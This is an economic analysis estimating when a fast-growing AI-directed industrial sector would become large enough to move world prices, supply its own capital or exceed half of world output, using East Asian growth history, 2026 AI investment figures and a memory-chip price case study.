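# When an AI-directed industrial sector stops being small relative to the human world economy

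## What it means for a fast-growing sector to be small

An AI-directed industrial sector is the set of factories, mines, power plants, robots and data centres in which AI systems make most of the decisions about what to produce and what to build next. Nothing today fully fits this description. Some writers on AI and economic growth expect such a sector to appear once AI can do the work that people do, and to grow very fast because it could use most of its output to expand. The outside economy is the rest of the world economy, which the sector would buy from and sell to.

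An AI-directed sector is expected to grow fast because the supply of human workers would not limit it. A firm that doubles its machines today must also find people to run them, and the workforce grows slowly however much anyone invests. Past a certain point extra factories are useless, so people consume most of what they produce. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, puts consumption at about four-fifths of output, with most of the rest going to replace worn-out equipment. Robots that can do a worker's job remove the limit, because factories can then build the robots that staff the next factories. In Binder's example, a $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of a $30-an-hour employee pays for itself in a thousand hours, or about six weeks.

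An industrial explosion is the accelerating physical growth that would follow once automated factories can build more automated factories. Binder estimates its pace from the US government's 2017 input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and finds that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. Construction delays lengthen the doubling time, but it stays well under two years. An economy that reinvested only half its output would double every 20 months. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) reaches a similar figure with a cruder calculation. US manufacturing produced $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of physical capital, so capital of that kind could replace itself in about two years, and better management by AI might shorten this to a year or less.

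Binder's yearly doubling applies to an economy that already contains every industry it needs. A new sector would have few robots, few of the machine tools that make robots, and no mines or chip plants of its own, so it would have to buy these things or their products from outside. In the first stage of Forethought's sequence, human workers take instructions from AI systems, so the sector would have to buy labour too. How fast it grows therefore depends on what the outside economy will sell it and at what price.

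### Prices, and who can move them

A price-taker is a buyer or seller too small for its own trades to change the market price, such as a single wheat farmer. How small it must be depends on elasticity, the percentage change in the quantity supplied or demanded when the price changes by one per cent. Suppose a new buyer wants copper equal to five per cent of current production, and nobody else cuts back. If the elasticity of supply is 5, the price has to rise by one per cent for producers to supply the extra copper. If it is 0.5, the price has to rise by about ten per cent.

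Economists apply the same idea to countries. A small open economy trades freely and takes world prices as given, whereas a large open economy shifts those prices when it buys or sells more. These shifts change the country's terms of trade, meaning its export prices relative to its import prices. If the price of the ships a country exports falls by ten per cent while the price of the oil it imports does not change, each ship buys ten per cent less oil, so the terms of trade have worsened by ten per cent.

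With these terms in hand, the argument that links AI to the growth of East Asia runs as follows.

1. South Korea and Taiwan accumulated capital far faster than the rest of the world. World markets sold them the machines and raw materials they could not make, and bought their exports, at prices that their own trade hardly changed.
2. An early AI-directed sector would be in the same position. It could buy turbines, chips and copper from an economy hundreds of times its size, and pay for them by selling there.
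3. The sector keeps doubling, and its purchases and sales double with it.
4. As it approaches the scale of the world economy, it no longer has a larger economy to trade with. The East Asian record then stops being evidence about what happens next.

The fourth step removes only one reason to expect rapid growth to continue. Whether it continues depends on what the sector can make for itself by then.

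### How small South Korea and Taiwan were

*Economic Growth in East Asia* reproduces Kim and Lau's growth accounts, in which South Korea's output grew 8.6 per cent a year from 1960 to 1990 and Taiwan's grew 8.7 per cent a year from 1953 to 1990. At those rates output doubles in a little over eight years. Capital accumulation accounts for 67 per cent of South Korea's growth and 72 per cent of Taiwan's, compared with 24 per cent of growth in the United States between 1948 and 1990.

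To find a country's share of world output, the country figure and the world figure must come from the same dataset. Angus Maddison's historical estimates supply both, in 1990 international dollars, a unit that corrects for differences in price levels between countries. Dividing Maddison's country figures by the totals in *World GDP, 20 Countries and Regional Totals, 0–1998 A.D* gives these shares:

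| Year | South Korea | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| 1973 | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| 1998 | 1.7% | 1.0% |

The 1973 row falls inside South Korea's fastest ten years of growth, 1965 to 1975, when output rose 3.7-fold according to the Penn World Table, another standard dataset. FRED carries the series as *Output-side Real GDP at chained Purchasing Power Parities for Republic of Korea*. Mixing sources is a mistake because their estimates differ. This series shows Korean output growing 19-fold between 1960 and 1990, while Kim and Lau's rate implies about 12-fold. At market exchange rates, which determine what a country can buy abroad, the early shares would be smaller than Maddison's because prices in poor countries are low.

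So each country grew fastest while it was well under one per cent of the world economy, and neither came near the point where the fourth step applies. If an economy starts at one per cent of world output and everyone else grows at three per cent a year, it must grow 99-fold relative to the rest of the world to match it, which is 6.6 doublings. At South Korea's 8.6 per cent a year that would take 87 years, and Korean growth slowed in the late 1990s, when the country was still below two per cent of world output. A sector that doubles every year would take about seven years. Catch-up economies can become large, as China did when its demand for iron ore and copper moved world prices in the 2000s, but China began with about a fifth of the world's people.

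### Why the return on capital did not fall

Growth that comes mostly from accumulating capital should slow down, because each new machine given to the same workers adds less output than the one before. South Korea and Taiwan seemed to escape these diminishing returns for decades. An influential explanation, in *Growth and Interdependence* (Ventura, 1997), combines a standard model of saving and investment with a standard result about trade.

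Rossi-Hansberg, in *Lecture 7*, sets the model out compactly. There are many countries, each with workers and capital that cannot cross borders. One worker in a given country makes A units of a labour-intensive good, and one unit of capital makes one unit of a capital-intensive good. Firms combine the two goods into a final product, which people consume or invest. The two goods trade freely at world prices p₁ (labour-intensive) and p₂ (capital-intensive). With k for the country's capital per person, its output per person is

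closed to trade: (kᵇ + Aᵇ)^(1/b)

open to trade: p₁A + p₂k

The number b measures how easily one good can replace the other; their elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − b). Each extra unit of capital adds less than the last in the closed economy, but in the open one it adds p₂ however much capital the country already has. Trade allows this because the country doesn't have to keep adding machines to the same industries. It moves workers and capital towards capital-intensive industries, exports the surplus and imports the labour-intensive goods it has stopped making. In *Factor Proportions and the Structure of Commodity Trade*, Romalis found this shift in the exports of South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore and Hong Kong.

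The world as a whole cannot avoid diminishing returns this way, because p₂ depends on the world's capital stock. When capital accumulates everywhere, capital-intensive goods become plentiful and their price falls relative to that of labour-intensive goods. Rossi-Hansberg describes diminishing returns in this model as "global but not local".

An example shows how one condition becomes the other. Suppose every country starts with A = 1 and k = 1, and b = −1, so that the two goods are poor substitutes. Output per person is then 0.50 everywhere, and both prices and the return on capital are 0.25. Now one country quadruples its capital while the others keep theirs unchanged. If its initial share of the world was m, world capital per person rises to 1 + 3m, and the return on capital becomes 1/(2 + 3m)².

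| Country's share of the world at the start | Return on capital afterwards | Its output per person afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| close to zero | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| 1% | 0.24 | 1.23 |
| 10% | 0.19 | 1.08 |
| 50% | 0.08 | 0.84 |
| 100% | 0.04 | 0.80 |

A country with one per cent of the world loses about three per cent of its return, which it would barely notice. A country with ten per cent loses a quarter. The bottom row also gives the result for a country of any size that does not trade. The losses in the table rise with size without any sudden jump, so any single cutoff for smallness depends partly on how much price movement one chooses to tolerate.

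Trade removes a constraint on growth, but it is not enough to produce a growth miracle. In the model, a miracle economy also has to save more than other countries or subsidise investment. In *Advanced Economic Growth*, Acemoglu works through the case of a country that becomes more patient than the rest. It grows steadily for a time at an unchanged return, until it is so large that the return falls and the accumulation ends. Acemoglu concludes that growth miracles of this kind belong to the "medium run".

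The return falls in the worked case because labour-intensive goods become scarce when nobody can manufacture workers. An AI-directed sector that builds its own robots can, in effect, manufacture workers, so the worked case is not a forecast for AI. Such a sector is closer to the model's case where the two goods substitute easily. With b = ½, quadrupling the whole world's capital lowers the return only from 2 to 1.5, and no amount of further accumulation takes it below 1. Growth can then go on without any outside economy. South Korea needed trade because its workforce could not grow as fast as its capital, whereas the young AI-directed sector needs trade because it cannot yet make most of its own equipment, a problem it might solve.

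Ventura's result has limits even for ordinary countries. Ventura (2005), in *A Global View of Economic Growth*, shows that trade fully offsets local diminishing returns only while a country's mix of capital and labour is not too extreme for the available industries to absorb. The result also assumes that a country's exports are interchangeable with everyone else's. In later work by Daron Acemoglu and Ventura, each country makes its own varieties of goods, so even a country that is tiny in the world economy can depress the prices of what it sells. By their estimate, as Rossi-Hansberg reports it, one percentage point of faster growth is associated with a 0.6 per cent worsening in the terms of trade. At that rate, an economy that doubled relative to the world while selling the same range of products would see its export prices fall by about 35 per cent. Acemoglu suggests that the two accounts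 may fit different goods and stages of development, with the first applying to standardised products, such as those the East Asian economies sold in the 1970s and 1980s, and the second to more specialised ones.

### Three thresholds

A sector can be small in one respect and large in another, so asking at what share of the world economy it stops being small is really asking several separate questions.

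The price threshold is the size at which the sector's purchases or sales noticeably move prices in a given market. Each market has its own threshold, and the sector may reach some of them very early. If a sector spends 0.5 per cent of world output a year, a fifth of it on one type of electrical equipment, and worldwide sales of that equipment total 0.4 per cent of world output, the sector buys a quarter of the equipment sold. Binder expects something like this at the start of the boom, with investors outbidding everyone else for machinery and construction workers while autonomous robots are still scarce. The second step of the East Asian argument would then fail in those markets from the outset, though the sector might still buy cement or grain while barely affecting their prices.

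The self-supply threshold is the size at which the sector adds more capital from its own output than it receives from outside. It comes from a simple growth model in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, in which investors divert a fraction of the existing economy's output into the sector every year and the sector reinvests everything it makes. The sector's own additions rise with its size and eventually exceed the inflow. The threshold depends on the size of the inflow and on the self-reproduction rate, the fastest yearly rate at which an automated economy can grow by reinvesting all its output. A higher self-reproduction rate lowers the threshold, and more outside investment raises it. Neither quantity depends on conditions in the copper market, so a sector might pass this threshold before or after it starts to move any particular price.

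At the majority threshold, the sector, or the country or bloc that holds it, produces more than half of world output. For the sector alone, the threshold share is 50 per cent by definition, so only the date has to be estimated. For a country or bloc, the share the sector must reach depends on how much else the country or bloc produces. Suppose a country produces 25 of the world's 100 units of output, and its AI-directed sector then adds new output while the rest of the world stays at 75. The country matches the rest of the world when the sector produces 50 units, a third of the new world total of 150, and any further growth in the sector gives the country a majority.

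## Measuring the sector and choosing what to compare it with

The relative size of an AI-directed sector depends on which facilities count as part of it and what it is compared with. It can be compared with world output, world investment, world output of capital goods (the machinery and equipment that firms use to produce things) or the market for a single input. With 2026 figures, these choices can move the result from under 1 per cent to 100 per cent.

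### Which facilities count

| What counts | A facility it includes | A facility it leaves out | What it helps to estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilities that AI directs | A factory with human workers where AI plans production and expansion | A robot-staffed factory under human managers | How much output the sector will reinvest |
| Facilities that AI owns or staffs | A robot-staffed factory under human managers | A factory with human owners and workers that follows an AI system's plans | Who receives the income, and how far growth still depends on workers |
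| Everything built to serve AI | A data centre or power station that people run for an AI company | A robot-run furniture factory | How much the buildout buys from other industries today |

This report uses the first row's definition of an AI-directed sector, because the sector's growth depends on who decides what to do with its output. Under this definition, the sector can grow without building anything, since an existing factory joins it as soon as a company hands the factory's management to an AI system.

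Wherever the boundary is drawn, each supplier must be counted as either inside or outside the sector. Suppose the sector buys $20 billion of turbines a year. If the turbine factory is outside, those are purchases from the outside economy. If the factory is inside, the sector is larger, but the turbine sales are internal, and the sector instead buys the factory's steel, parts and labour from outside. Counting the factory as part of the sector while still listing the turbines as outside purchases overstates the sector's demand on the rest of the economy. This mistake is easiest to make with the widest boundary, because nearly every industry supplies something that ends up in a data centre.

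### The 2026 buildout as a stand-in

Nothing today fully fits the first row, so estimates have to start from the third, for which banks and research firms publish figures. The buildout in that row is only a proxy for an AI-directed sector, because company executives still decide how much to spend and human crews still put up the buildings.

The composition of current AI investment is different too. The baseline in Goldman Sachs Global Institute's *Tracking Trillions* (2026) divides $765 billion of AI investment in 2026 into $494 billion for computing equipment, $232 billion for data centres and $39 billion for power. None of these categories covers the factories and mines that an industrial explosion would need. Axios' *Goldman bankers say the next AI boom is in the physical economy* (2026) reports that the bank regards AI investment in factories, mines and utilities as the next phase. The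 current figures can therefore help estimate how much money an early sector might spend, but not reliably how much it could produce for itself.

A common shortcut is to add up the capital expenditure of the hyperscalers, the large US technology companies that run data centres for cloud computing and AI. Analysts expected this to reach $794 billion in 2026. The total leaves out private companies and firms outside the United States, includes some spending unrelated to AI, and counts projects abroad as American. Goldman Sachs's *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) corrects this total as follows.

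1. Subtract what the hyperscalers spent in 2022, on the view that nearly all the increase since then has gone to AI.
2. Add AI spending by other listed companies, by important private ones and by firms outside the United States.
3. Leave out financial leases where possible. Otherwise the same server could count once for the company that leases it and again for the company that bought it.
4. Assign the spending to countries using the announced locations of projects.

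The result is $1 trillion worldwide, of which $581 billion is in the United States. The shortcut was thus about $200 billion too low for the world and $200 billion too high for the United States. Goldman's economists also estimated the totals from company profits and from official investment and trade data, and both methods gave nearly the same answer. They forecast these shares of output:

| Year | US AI investment as a share of US output | World AI investment as a share of world output |
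|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1.8% | 0.9% |
| 2027 | 2.5% | 1.3% |
| 2028 | 2.8% | 1.4% |

Those forecasts date from August. Goldman's November outlook is higher, at $1.1 trillion for 2026 and $1.8 trillion for 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Goldman Projects Global AI Investment Will Reach $1.8 Trillion in 2027* (2026). The Commonwealth Bank of Australia had also estimated about $1 trillion, or one per cent of world output, in *AI investment surge set to lift global economic growth and reshape trade* (2026), a figure that includes industries further up the supply chain.

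Other totals for the same year differ far more than the Goldman revisions do. *AI and the global economy* (2026), by Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues at the Bank for International Settlements, puts current AI investment at $500 billion. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) said in its annual report that private AI investment might exceed $2 trillion, according to the Chinese outlet Jiemian (界面新闻, *IMF：2026年全球AI投资规模或突破2万亿美元*, 2026). The research firm Gartner's total has the widest scope, covering software and services as well as infrastructure. Its infrastructure figure alone is $1.56 trillion for 2026 (EconoTimes, *Gartner Forecasts Global AI Spending Will Reach $4.05 Trillion in 2027*, 2026).

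| Source of the estimate | What it counts | 2026 total | Share of world output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aldasoro and colleagues | AI-related investment | $0.5 trillion | 0.4% |
| Goldman Sachs Global Institute | Computing equipment, data centres, power | $0.77 trillion | 0.6% |
| Goldman Sachs, August | AI capital expenditure by listed and private firms | $1.0 trillion | 0.8% |
| Goldman Sachs, November, in EconoTimes | AI investment | $1.1 trillion | 0.9% |
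| Gartner, in EconoTimes | AI infrastructure | $1.56 trillion | 1.2% |
| IMF, in 界面新闻 | Private AI investment | over $2 trillion | over 1.6% |
| Gartner | All AI spending | about $2.7 trillion | 2.2% |

The shares in the last column all use the same denominator, so Goldman's August total comes out at 0.8 per cent rather than the bank's own 0.9 per cent. Gartner's total for all AI spending is a weak basis for estimating the sector's size because adding services to infrastructure can count the same money twice. When a company pays for an AI service, it helps pay for the server that runs it. Goldman's figure has the clearest method, so the examples below use $1 trillion.

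### What to divide by

The broadest totals to compare the sector with are world output and world investment. The IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) projects world output of $126.3 trillion in 2026 at market exchange rates, and world investment of 25.9 per cent of that, or about $32.7 trillion. These projections date from April but are still usable, because the IMF's October forecast for world growth in 2026 was 3.1 per cent, the same as in April (Kurtenbach 2026, *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*).

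The appendix has no total for capital goods. We can use $10.9 trillion as a placeholder, which assumes that a third of world investment goes to machinery and equipment and the rest to buildings, roads, software and so on. The numerator should include only the equipment in the AI buildout. Computing equipment is 65 per cent of the Global Institute's baseline, and a common rule of thumb is that equipment makes up three-quarters of the cost of a new data centre, so $0.7 trillion is a reasonable figure.

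| Denominator | Its size in 2026 | AI spending to compare with it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| World output | $126.3 trillion | $1 trillion | 0.8% |
| World investment | $32.7 trillion | $1 trillion | 3.1% |
| World output of capital goods (assumed) | $10.9 trillion | $0.7 trillion | 6% |
| AI-optimised servers | $0.53 trillion | $0.53 trillion | 100% |

With Goldman's November totals, the share of world investment is 3.4 per cent in 2026 and 5.2 per cent in 2027.

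The last row uses Gartner's forecast for servers designed to run AI. The share is 100 per cent by definition, because only the AI sector buys them, so it is little help in judging whether the buildout is straining its suppliers. A better market definition includes everything the same suppliers could make with the same plant. A factory that makes memory chips for AI servers can also make them for phones, so the relevant market is memory chips for all uses. The broader category of information technology also gives a less trivial share. *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026) puts United States investment in data centres and computer hardware factories at one per cent of output in mid-2025, and all investment in information technology at five per cent. The AI-related part was therefore a fifth of the wider category.

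Some markets also need a national or regional denominator. Chips are cheap to ship, but an electrician in Texas can't wire a data centre in Malaysia. The buildout is concentrated in the United States, which has about a quarter of world output and 58 per cent of the AI investment in Goldman's estimate. Goldman puts US AI investment at 1.8 per cent of US output in 2026 and 2.5 per cent in 2027. Investment of all kinds is 21.4 per cent of US output, so those figures amount to 8 and 12 per cent of US investment. The central case in a Brookings paper is higher, with US spending on AI infrastructure averaging 3.63 per cent of output through 2032, according to EconoTimes' *AI Infrastructure Scenario Would Top Past U.S. Investment Booms by GDP Share* (2026). That would be about 17 per cent of US investment at the current investment rate.

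None of these shares is extraordinary for a whole economy. According to Goldman Sachs, investment in earlier general-purpose technologies peaked at between two and five per cent of output. In January 2026, Aldasoro and colleagues found that Japan's commercial property boom of the 1980s and Australia's later mining boom were more than five times as large, relative to output, as the US AI boom was at that point. But a boom of this size can still dominate demand in the industries that supply it.

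Each of the three thresholds needs its own denominator. The price threshold uses the market for a particular input or output, the self-supply threshold uses the outside economy's output, and the majority threshold uses world output.

### How quickly one per cent becomes large

Suppose the sector's output starts at one per cent of the outside economy's and doubles every year.

| Years from the start | Sector relative to a static outside economy | Sector relative to an outside economy growing 3.1% a year | Sector's share of the two combined, static case |
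|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 3 | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| 5 | 32% | 27% | 24% |
| 6 | 64% | 53% | 39% |
| 7 | 128% | 103% | 56% |

If the outside economy does not grow, the sector passes 30 per cent of its size just before the end of the fifth year. Ordinary growth outside delays this by less than three months. The last column differs from the second because the world total includes the sector's own output. When the sector is 32 per cent of the size of the outside economy, it is 24 per cent of the world economy. Anyone giving an estimate should say which share they are using.

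For other starting points, the number of doublings is log₂(target ÷ start), and multiplying that by the doubling time gives the number of years. Going from one per cent to 30 per cent takes log₂(30), or 4.9 doublings, and each halving of the starting size adds one more. The smallest and largest 2026 totals in the table of estimates, $0.5 trillion and $2.7 trillion, are about two and a half doublings apart, so for a sector that doubles yearly, the choice between them moves the date by about two and a half years. The doubling time matters more, because increasing it from one year to two lengthens the growth from one to 30 per cent from 4.9 years to almost ten.

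The boundary matters most when the sector starts from almost nothing. If AI systems direct facilities producing $10 billion a year, or 0.008 per cent of world output, the sector must double about twelve times to reach 30 per cent. It can start from one per cent, and so need fewer doublings, only if AI systems take over directing facilities on the scale of today's buildout, or if investors pay for a new set of similar size.

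The buildout is growing quickly, but the forecasts do not have it doubling every year. The rise from $1.1 trillion to $1.8 trillion in Goldman's November outlook implies a doubling time of 17 months. The August forecast has growth slowing sharply after that, with the world share rising only from 1.3 to 1.4 per cent between 2027 and 2028. In the Goldman Sachs Global Institute baseline, yearly investment takes a little under four years to double. Yearly doubling is an assumption about factories that build factories, and current spending data neither supports nor refutes it.

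### Where the measurement goes wrong

The figures above are for investment, which is what companies spend on new capital. The sector's output is its value added, the value of what it produces minus what it buys from other firms. The doubling table tracks output, so starting it at one per cent because AI investment is one per cent of world output confuses investment with output. Dividing the value of new capital by the capital-output ratio, which is the capital needed to produce one unit of value added a year, gives the output that capital can produce. For US manufacturing, the ratio is about two, based on Forethought's figures. At that ratio, $1 trillion of new capital can produce about $0.5 trillion of value added a year, or 0.4 per cent of world output.

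The total stock of AI capital matters as well as the amount added in one year. Goldman Sachs puts total AI investment since 2022 at $1.8 trillion by the end of 2026, which at the same ratio could produce about $0.9 trillion a year, or 0.7 per cent of world output. This output estimate is probably too high, because chips wear out or become obsolete much faster than factory buildings, and some facilities are still under construction. Investment equals value added only in a sector that pays for all its investment from its own output and uses that output for nothing else.

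Imports can also lead to overcounting. When a US company buys a $1 million server from Taiwan, US investment rises by $1 million, but national accountants subtract imports when they calculate GDP, so US output does not change. Aldasoro and colleagues estimate that data centres and chip factories added 0.4 percentage points a year to US growth over three years, but warn that this may be too high because some of the equipment came from abroad. CBA estimates that other economies will supply 58 per cent of the hyperscalers' AI investment. If that share applies to all of the $740 billion that the bank expects them to spend in 2026, about $430 billion will go to other economies. Adding the Asian production of this equipment to the American purchases would then give $1.17 trillion for $740 billion of goods. Counting either what buyers spend or the value that each producer adds, and using the same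 method in every country, avoids this double counting.

Market exchange rates suit questions about what the sector can buy abroad, but they mislead about physical quantities such as concrete or hours of building labour, which cost less in poor countries. At purchasing power parity, which values output at common prices, the IMF projects world output of $222.8 trillion in 2026, 76 per cent more than at market rates. Dividing $1 trillion by this gives 0.45 per cent, but the result is correct only if the $1 trillion is also in common prices. If construction costs half as much in one country as in the United States, $10 billion of construction there should count as $20 billion. Chips need little adjustment because their price is similar everywhere. For copper or electricity, it is safer to divide tonnes by tonnes or gigawatts by gigawatts instead of using money values.

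Even a consistent measure of GDP is hard to interpret when some prices move much faster than others. Growth in spending overstates growth in output when prices are rising, and Aldasoro and colleagues find that higher prices account for a large part of the recent growth in exports of AI-related goods. If prices rose by 20 per cent in the year that Goldman expects AI spending to rise from $1.1 trillion to $1.8 trillion, the quantity of equipment would grow by 36 per cent rather than 64, and its doubling time would be 27 months rather than 17. Real GDP removes price changes, but it also leaves out the income a country gains when its export prices rise. South Korea, Taiwan, Malaysia and Singapore sell AI equipment at rising prices, so their incomes have grown substantially more than the volume of goods they produce.

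A successful AI-directed sector would probably push prices the other way, by making its own products cheaper. Suppose its physical output starts at 1 per cent of the outside economy and doubles every year, while the price of its products falls by 30 per cent a year relative to other goods. After five years, the sector's output is 32 per cent of the outside economy at the original prices and 5 per cent at current ones. The first figure better reflects how much copper and electricity the sector uses, provided each unit still takes the same inputs to make. The second is closer to what the sector could buy from everyone else by selling its output.

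## Estimating when the sector's purchases raise input prices

Each market has its own price threshold, so each of the sector's inputs needs a separate estimate. The procedure for each input is as follows.

1. Measure the market, counting everything the same suppliers could make with the same plant. Then work out how much the sector adds to the demand those suppliers had planned for.
2. Find the elasticity of supply.
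3. Find the elasticity of other buyers' demand.
4. Compute the price rise and compare it with the largest rise that still seems negligible, such as ten per cent.

### From added demand to a price rise

Suppose the price of an input rises by x per cent. Producers sell more, by x times the elasticity of supply. Other buyers purchase less, by x times the elasticity of their demand. Both responses free up some of the input for the sector, and the price stops rising once they free up as much as the sector is adding. This gives a rule for small changes:

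price rise = added demand as a share of the market ÷ (elasticity of supply + elasticity of other buyers' demand)

An input that is slow to expand and hard to do without might have a supply elasticity of 0.2 and a demand elasticity of 0.3 among other buyers. These assumed values add up to 0.5, so if the sector adds five per cent to demand, the price rises by about ten per cent. Producers supply two of the five percentage points, and other buyers give up the remaining three.

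For larger changes the rule understates the rise. If both elasticities stay constant, the new price p, as a multiple of the old one, solves

p^0.2 = p^(−0.3) + a

where a is the added demand as a share of the original market. The left side is supply, and the right side is what other buyers still purchase plus what the sector adds.

| Added demand | New price by the rule | New price with constant elasticities | Producers sell | Other buyers purchase |
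|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.1 times | 1.1 times | 2% more | 3% less |
| 10% | 1.2 times | 1.2 times | 4% more | 6% less |
| 25% | 1.5 times | 1.7 times | 11% more | 14% less |
| 50% | 2 times | 2.8 times | 23% more | 27% less |
| 100% | 3 times | 8.4 times | 53% more | 47% less |

At 50 per cent, the rule gives a price twice the old level, but the price reaches about 2.8 times that level. Most of the gap comes from compounding, since a hundred successive rises of one per cent multiply a price by 2.7. The rest arises because each rise leaves other buyers with less to give up.

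The rule also needs adjusting when the sector is already a big customer, because other buyers' elasticity applies only to their share of the market. If the sector takes half the market and doesn't cut back when the price rises, the other buyers' elasticity of 0.3 adds only 0.15 to the combined elasticity. The combined elasticity falls to 0.35, so another five per cent of demand raises the price by 14 per cent instead of ten.

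### Finding the elasticities

Economists have estimated elasticities for traded commodities such as oil and copper. Specialised equipment often has no published figure, so a rough one has to be estimated from how buyers use the input. If memory chips make up 15 per cent of the price of a phone, and phone sales fall by one per cent for each one per cent rise in phone prices, phone makers' demand for memory has an elasticity of about 0.15. Inputs that make up a small share of a finished product's price therefore tend to have low elasticities. The elasticity rises as the input gets more expensive, because the input then makes up more of the product's price.

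How much producers can increase supply depends on how long they have had to respond. Within a few months they can run down stocks, add shifts and switch production lines between products. Over a year or two they can install better machines in existing buildings. After that they can open new plants, and if each new plant costs no more than the last, the price eventually falls back towards its old level. The same input might have a supply elasticity of 0.1 over a quarter and well above 1 over five years.

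A sector that doubles every year benefits little from the long-run response. Suppose plants take three years to build and producers order enough of them to meet current demand. Suppose also that existing plants and other buyers respond with the elasticities of 0.2 and 0.3, and that the sector's purchases have grown to 32 per cent of the original market.

- If those purchases doubled every year, they were only 4 per cent of the market when producers ordered the plants that are opening now. Capacity is 28 points short, and the price is about 75 per cent higher.
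- If they doubled every ten years, they were already 26 per cent of the market three years ago. Capacity is 6 points short, and the price is about 12 per cent higher.

The sector is the same size in both cases. Producers could avoid the shortage by building ahead of demand, but a plant sized for eight times today's orders would stand mostly idle if the doubling stopped. So far the suppliers of AI equipment have not built that far ahead. Aldasoro and colleagues attribute part of the recent rise in input prices to AI firms' investment running far ahead of chip makers'.

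### Memory chips

The method can be tested on the buildout of 2025 and 2026, most clearly with memory chips. DRAM is the working memory in servers, personal computers and phones. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a more expensive form of DRAM for AI processors. Both are made on the same production lines, so a chip maker that produces more HBM has less capacity for ordinary DRAM (S&P Global, 2026).

AI's share of this market depends on what is counted and in what unit. An estimate relayed in TrendForce's *AI Reportedly to Consume 20% of Global DRAM Wafer Capacity in 2026* (2025) counts high-speed memory for cloud AI and measures it by the silicon wafers it uses. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) puts HBM and server memory modules together at 51 per cent of DRAM supply in 2026, measured in bits. That figure includes memory for servers that do no AI work, so it is closer to an upper limit.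 Wafers are the better unit for this purpose because HBM uses far more of them per bit than ordinary DRAM.

Contract prices for ordinary DRAM rose by 45 to 50 per cent in the last quarter of 2025, according to Evertiq (2026). TrendForce's *Memory Price Outlook for 1Q26 Sharply Upgraded* (2026) forecast a further rise of 90 to 95 per cent in the first quarter of 2026, and its *AI Server Demand to Drive Memory Contract Price Increases in 2Q26* (2026) forecast 58 to 63 per cent in the second. The forecast rises for the third and fourth quarters were smaller, at 13 to 18 per cent and 10 to 15 per cent. Compounding the midpoints gives a price in the fourth quarter of 2026 almost six times as high as in the third quarter of 2025. TrendForce's separate figures for server DRAM, a rise of 64 per cent in the second half of 2025 and about 270 per cent in 2026, give almost the same multiple.

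Phone makers lost the most visible sales. *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026* (Popal, Jeronimo and Reith, 2026) forecast that shipments would fall to just over a billion phones while the average price rose by 27.6 per cent to $581. Part of that price rise reflects the disappearance of cheap models. Phone makers sold 173 million phones under $100 in 2025, and sales of these phones fell by almost 60 per cent in the second quarter of 2026. Apple's shipments were on course to fall by only 1.3 per cent over the year, against 24.3 per cent for Android phones. IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that total shipments fell by 22 per cent in the third quarter, more than the 16.7 per cent forecast for the whole year.

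These figures allow a rough estimate of other buyers' elasticity. In the third quarter, memory cost phone makers about 4.5 times as much as a year earlier, and they shipped 0.78 times as many phones. This gives an elasticity of ln(0.78) ÷ ln(4.5), or 0.17 in magnitude. The full-year forecast gives 0.13. Both are about half the 0.3 assumed earlier, though they measure phone shipments rather than memory purchases, and makers can change how much memory each phone contains.

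If the elasticity is 0.15 for other buyers and an assumed 0.1 for supply, added demand must equal 43 per cent of the original market to raise the price sixfold. That is 36 per cent of the enlarged market, between the narrow and broad estimates of AI's share. With elasticities of 0.3 for other buyers and 0.2 for supply, added demand would have to equal 85 per cent of the original market, which is a larger share of the enlarged market than all servers take. The lower elasticities therefore fit better. If something else caused part of the price rise, they would imply less AI demand.

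#### What else raised memory prices

Supply cuts and extra demand both raise prices, but supply cuts reduce the quantity sold, while extra demand increases it. TrendForce's latest survey, reported in 第一财经's *机构：北美CSP追加订单驱动，第三季度DRAM产业营收季增24.5%* (2026), has shipments measured in bits still growing in the fourth quarter. *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) reports that industry sources expect leading manufacturers to supply 30 to 50 per cent less over the next two to three quarters. The two accounts may be compatible if manufacturers are cutting off some customers to serve others. If total output did fall that much, the diagnosis for 2027 would change, but the fall could not explain the steep price rises a year earlier.

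Stockpiling has probably added to the rise. TrendForce's *Server DRAM Industry Analysis-3Q26* describes buyers building up reserves so that missing memory does not delay server assembly. These purchases raise prices now and lower them later, when buyers use up their reserves. Tariffs are a weak explanation for a worldwide rise of this size because they mainly raise prices in the country that imposes them.

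Reported shortages are also easy to misuse, because the rule applies to the demand AI added before anyone adjusted. TrendForce's *Diverging Memory Market Outlook in 2027 as DRAM Supply Remains Tight* (2026) estimates that DRAM supply was only one to two per cent below demand in 2026. With a gap of two per cent, the rule predicts a price rise of eight per cent, even with a combined elasticity of 0.25. The actual rise was about sixty times as large. A gap that small makes sense if it is what remained after high prices drove other buyers away.

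#### New capacity

Higher spending by memory makers could add little to supply in 2026. TrendForce (2025) reported that the industry was short of cleanrooms, the dust-free halls that chip production needs, and that Micron's new American plant would not open before 2027. Several other new plants are due to raise output in the second half of 2027 but won't produce substantial volumes until 2028. By then, at least two years will have passed since prices began rising sharply, long enough for a buyer whose purchases double every year to quadruple them.

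Price rises slowed well before the new plants opened. In a mid-2026 survey, TrendForce found that makers of phones and personal computers were reaching the limit of what they could afford, as one would expect once memory had become a large part of a device's cost. Long-term contracts with price ceilings also now cover nearly half of DRAM purchases. The ceilings hold down the average contract price, so it understates how scarce memory is for buyers without such contracts. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) gives forecasts that the quarterly rise will shrink to between zero and five per cent by late 2027.

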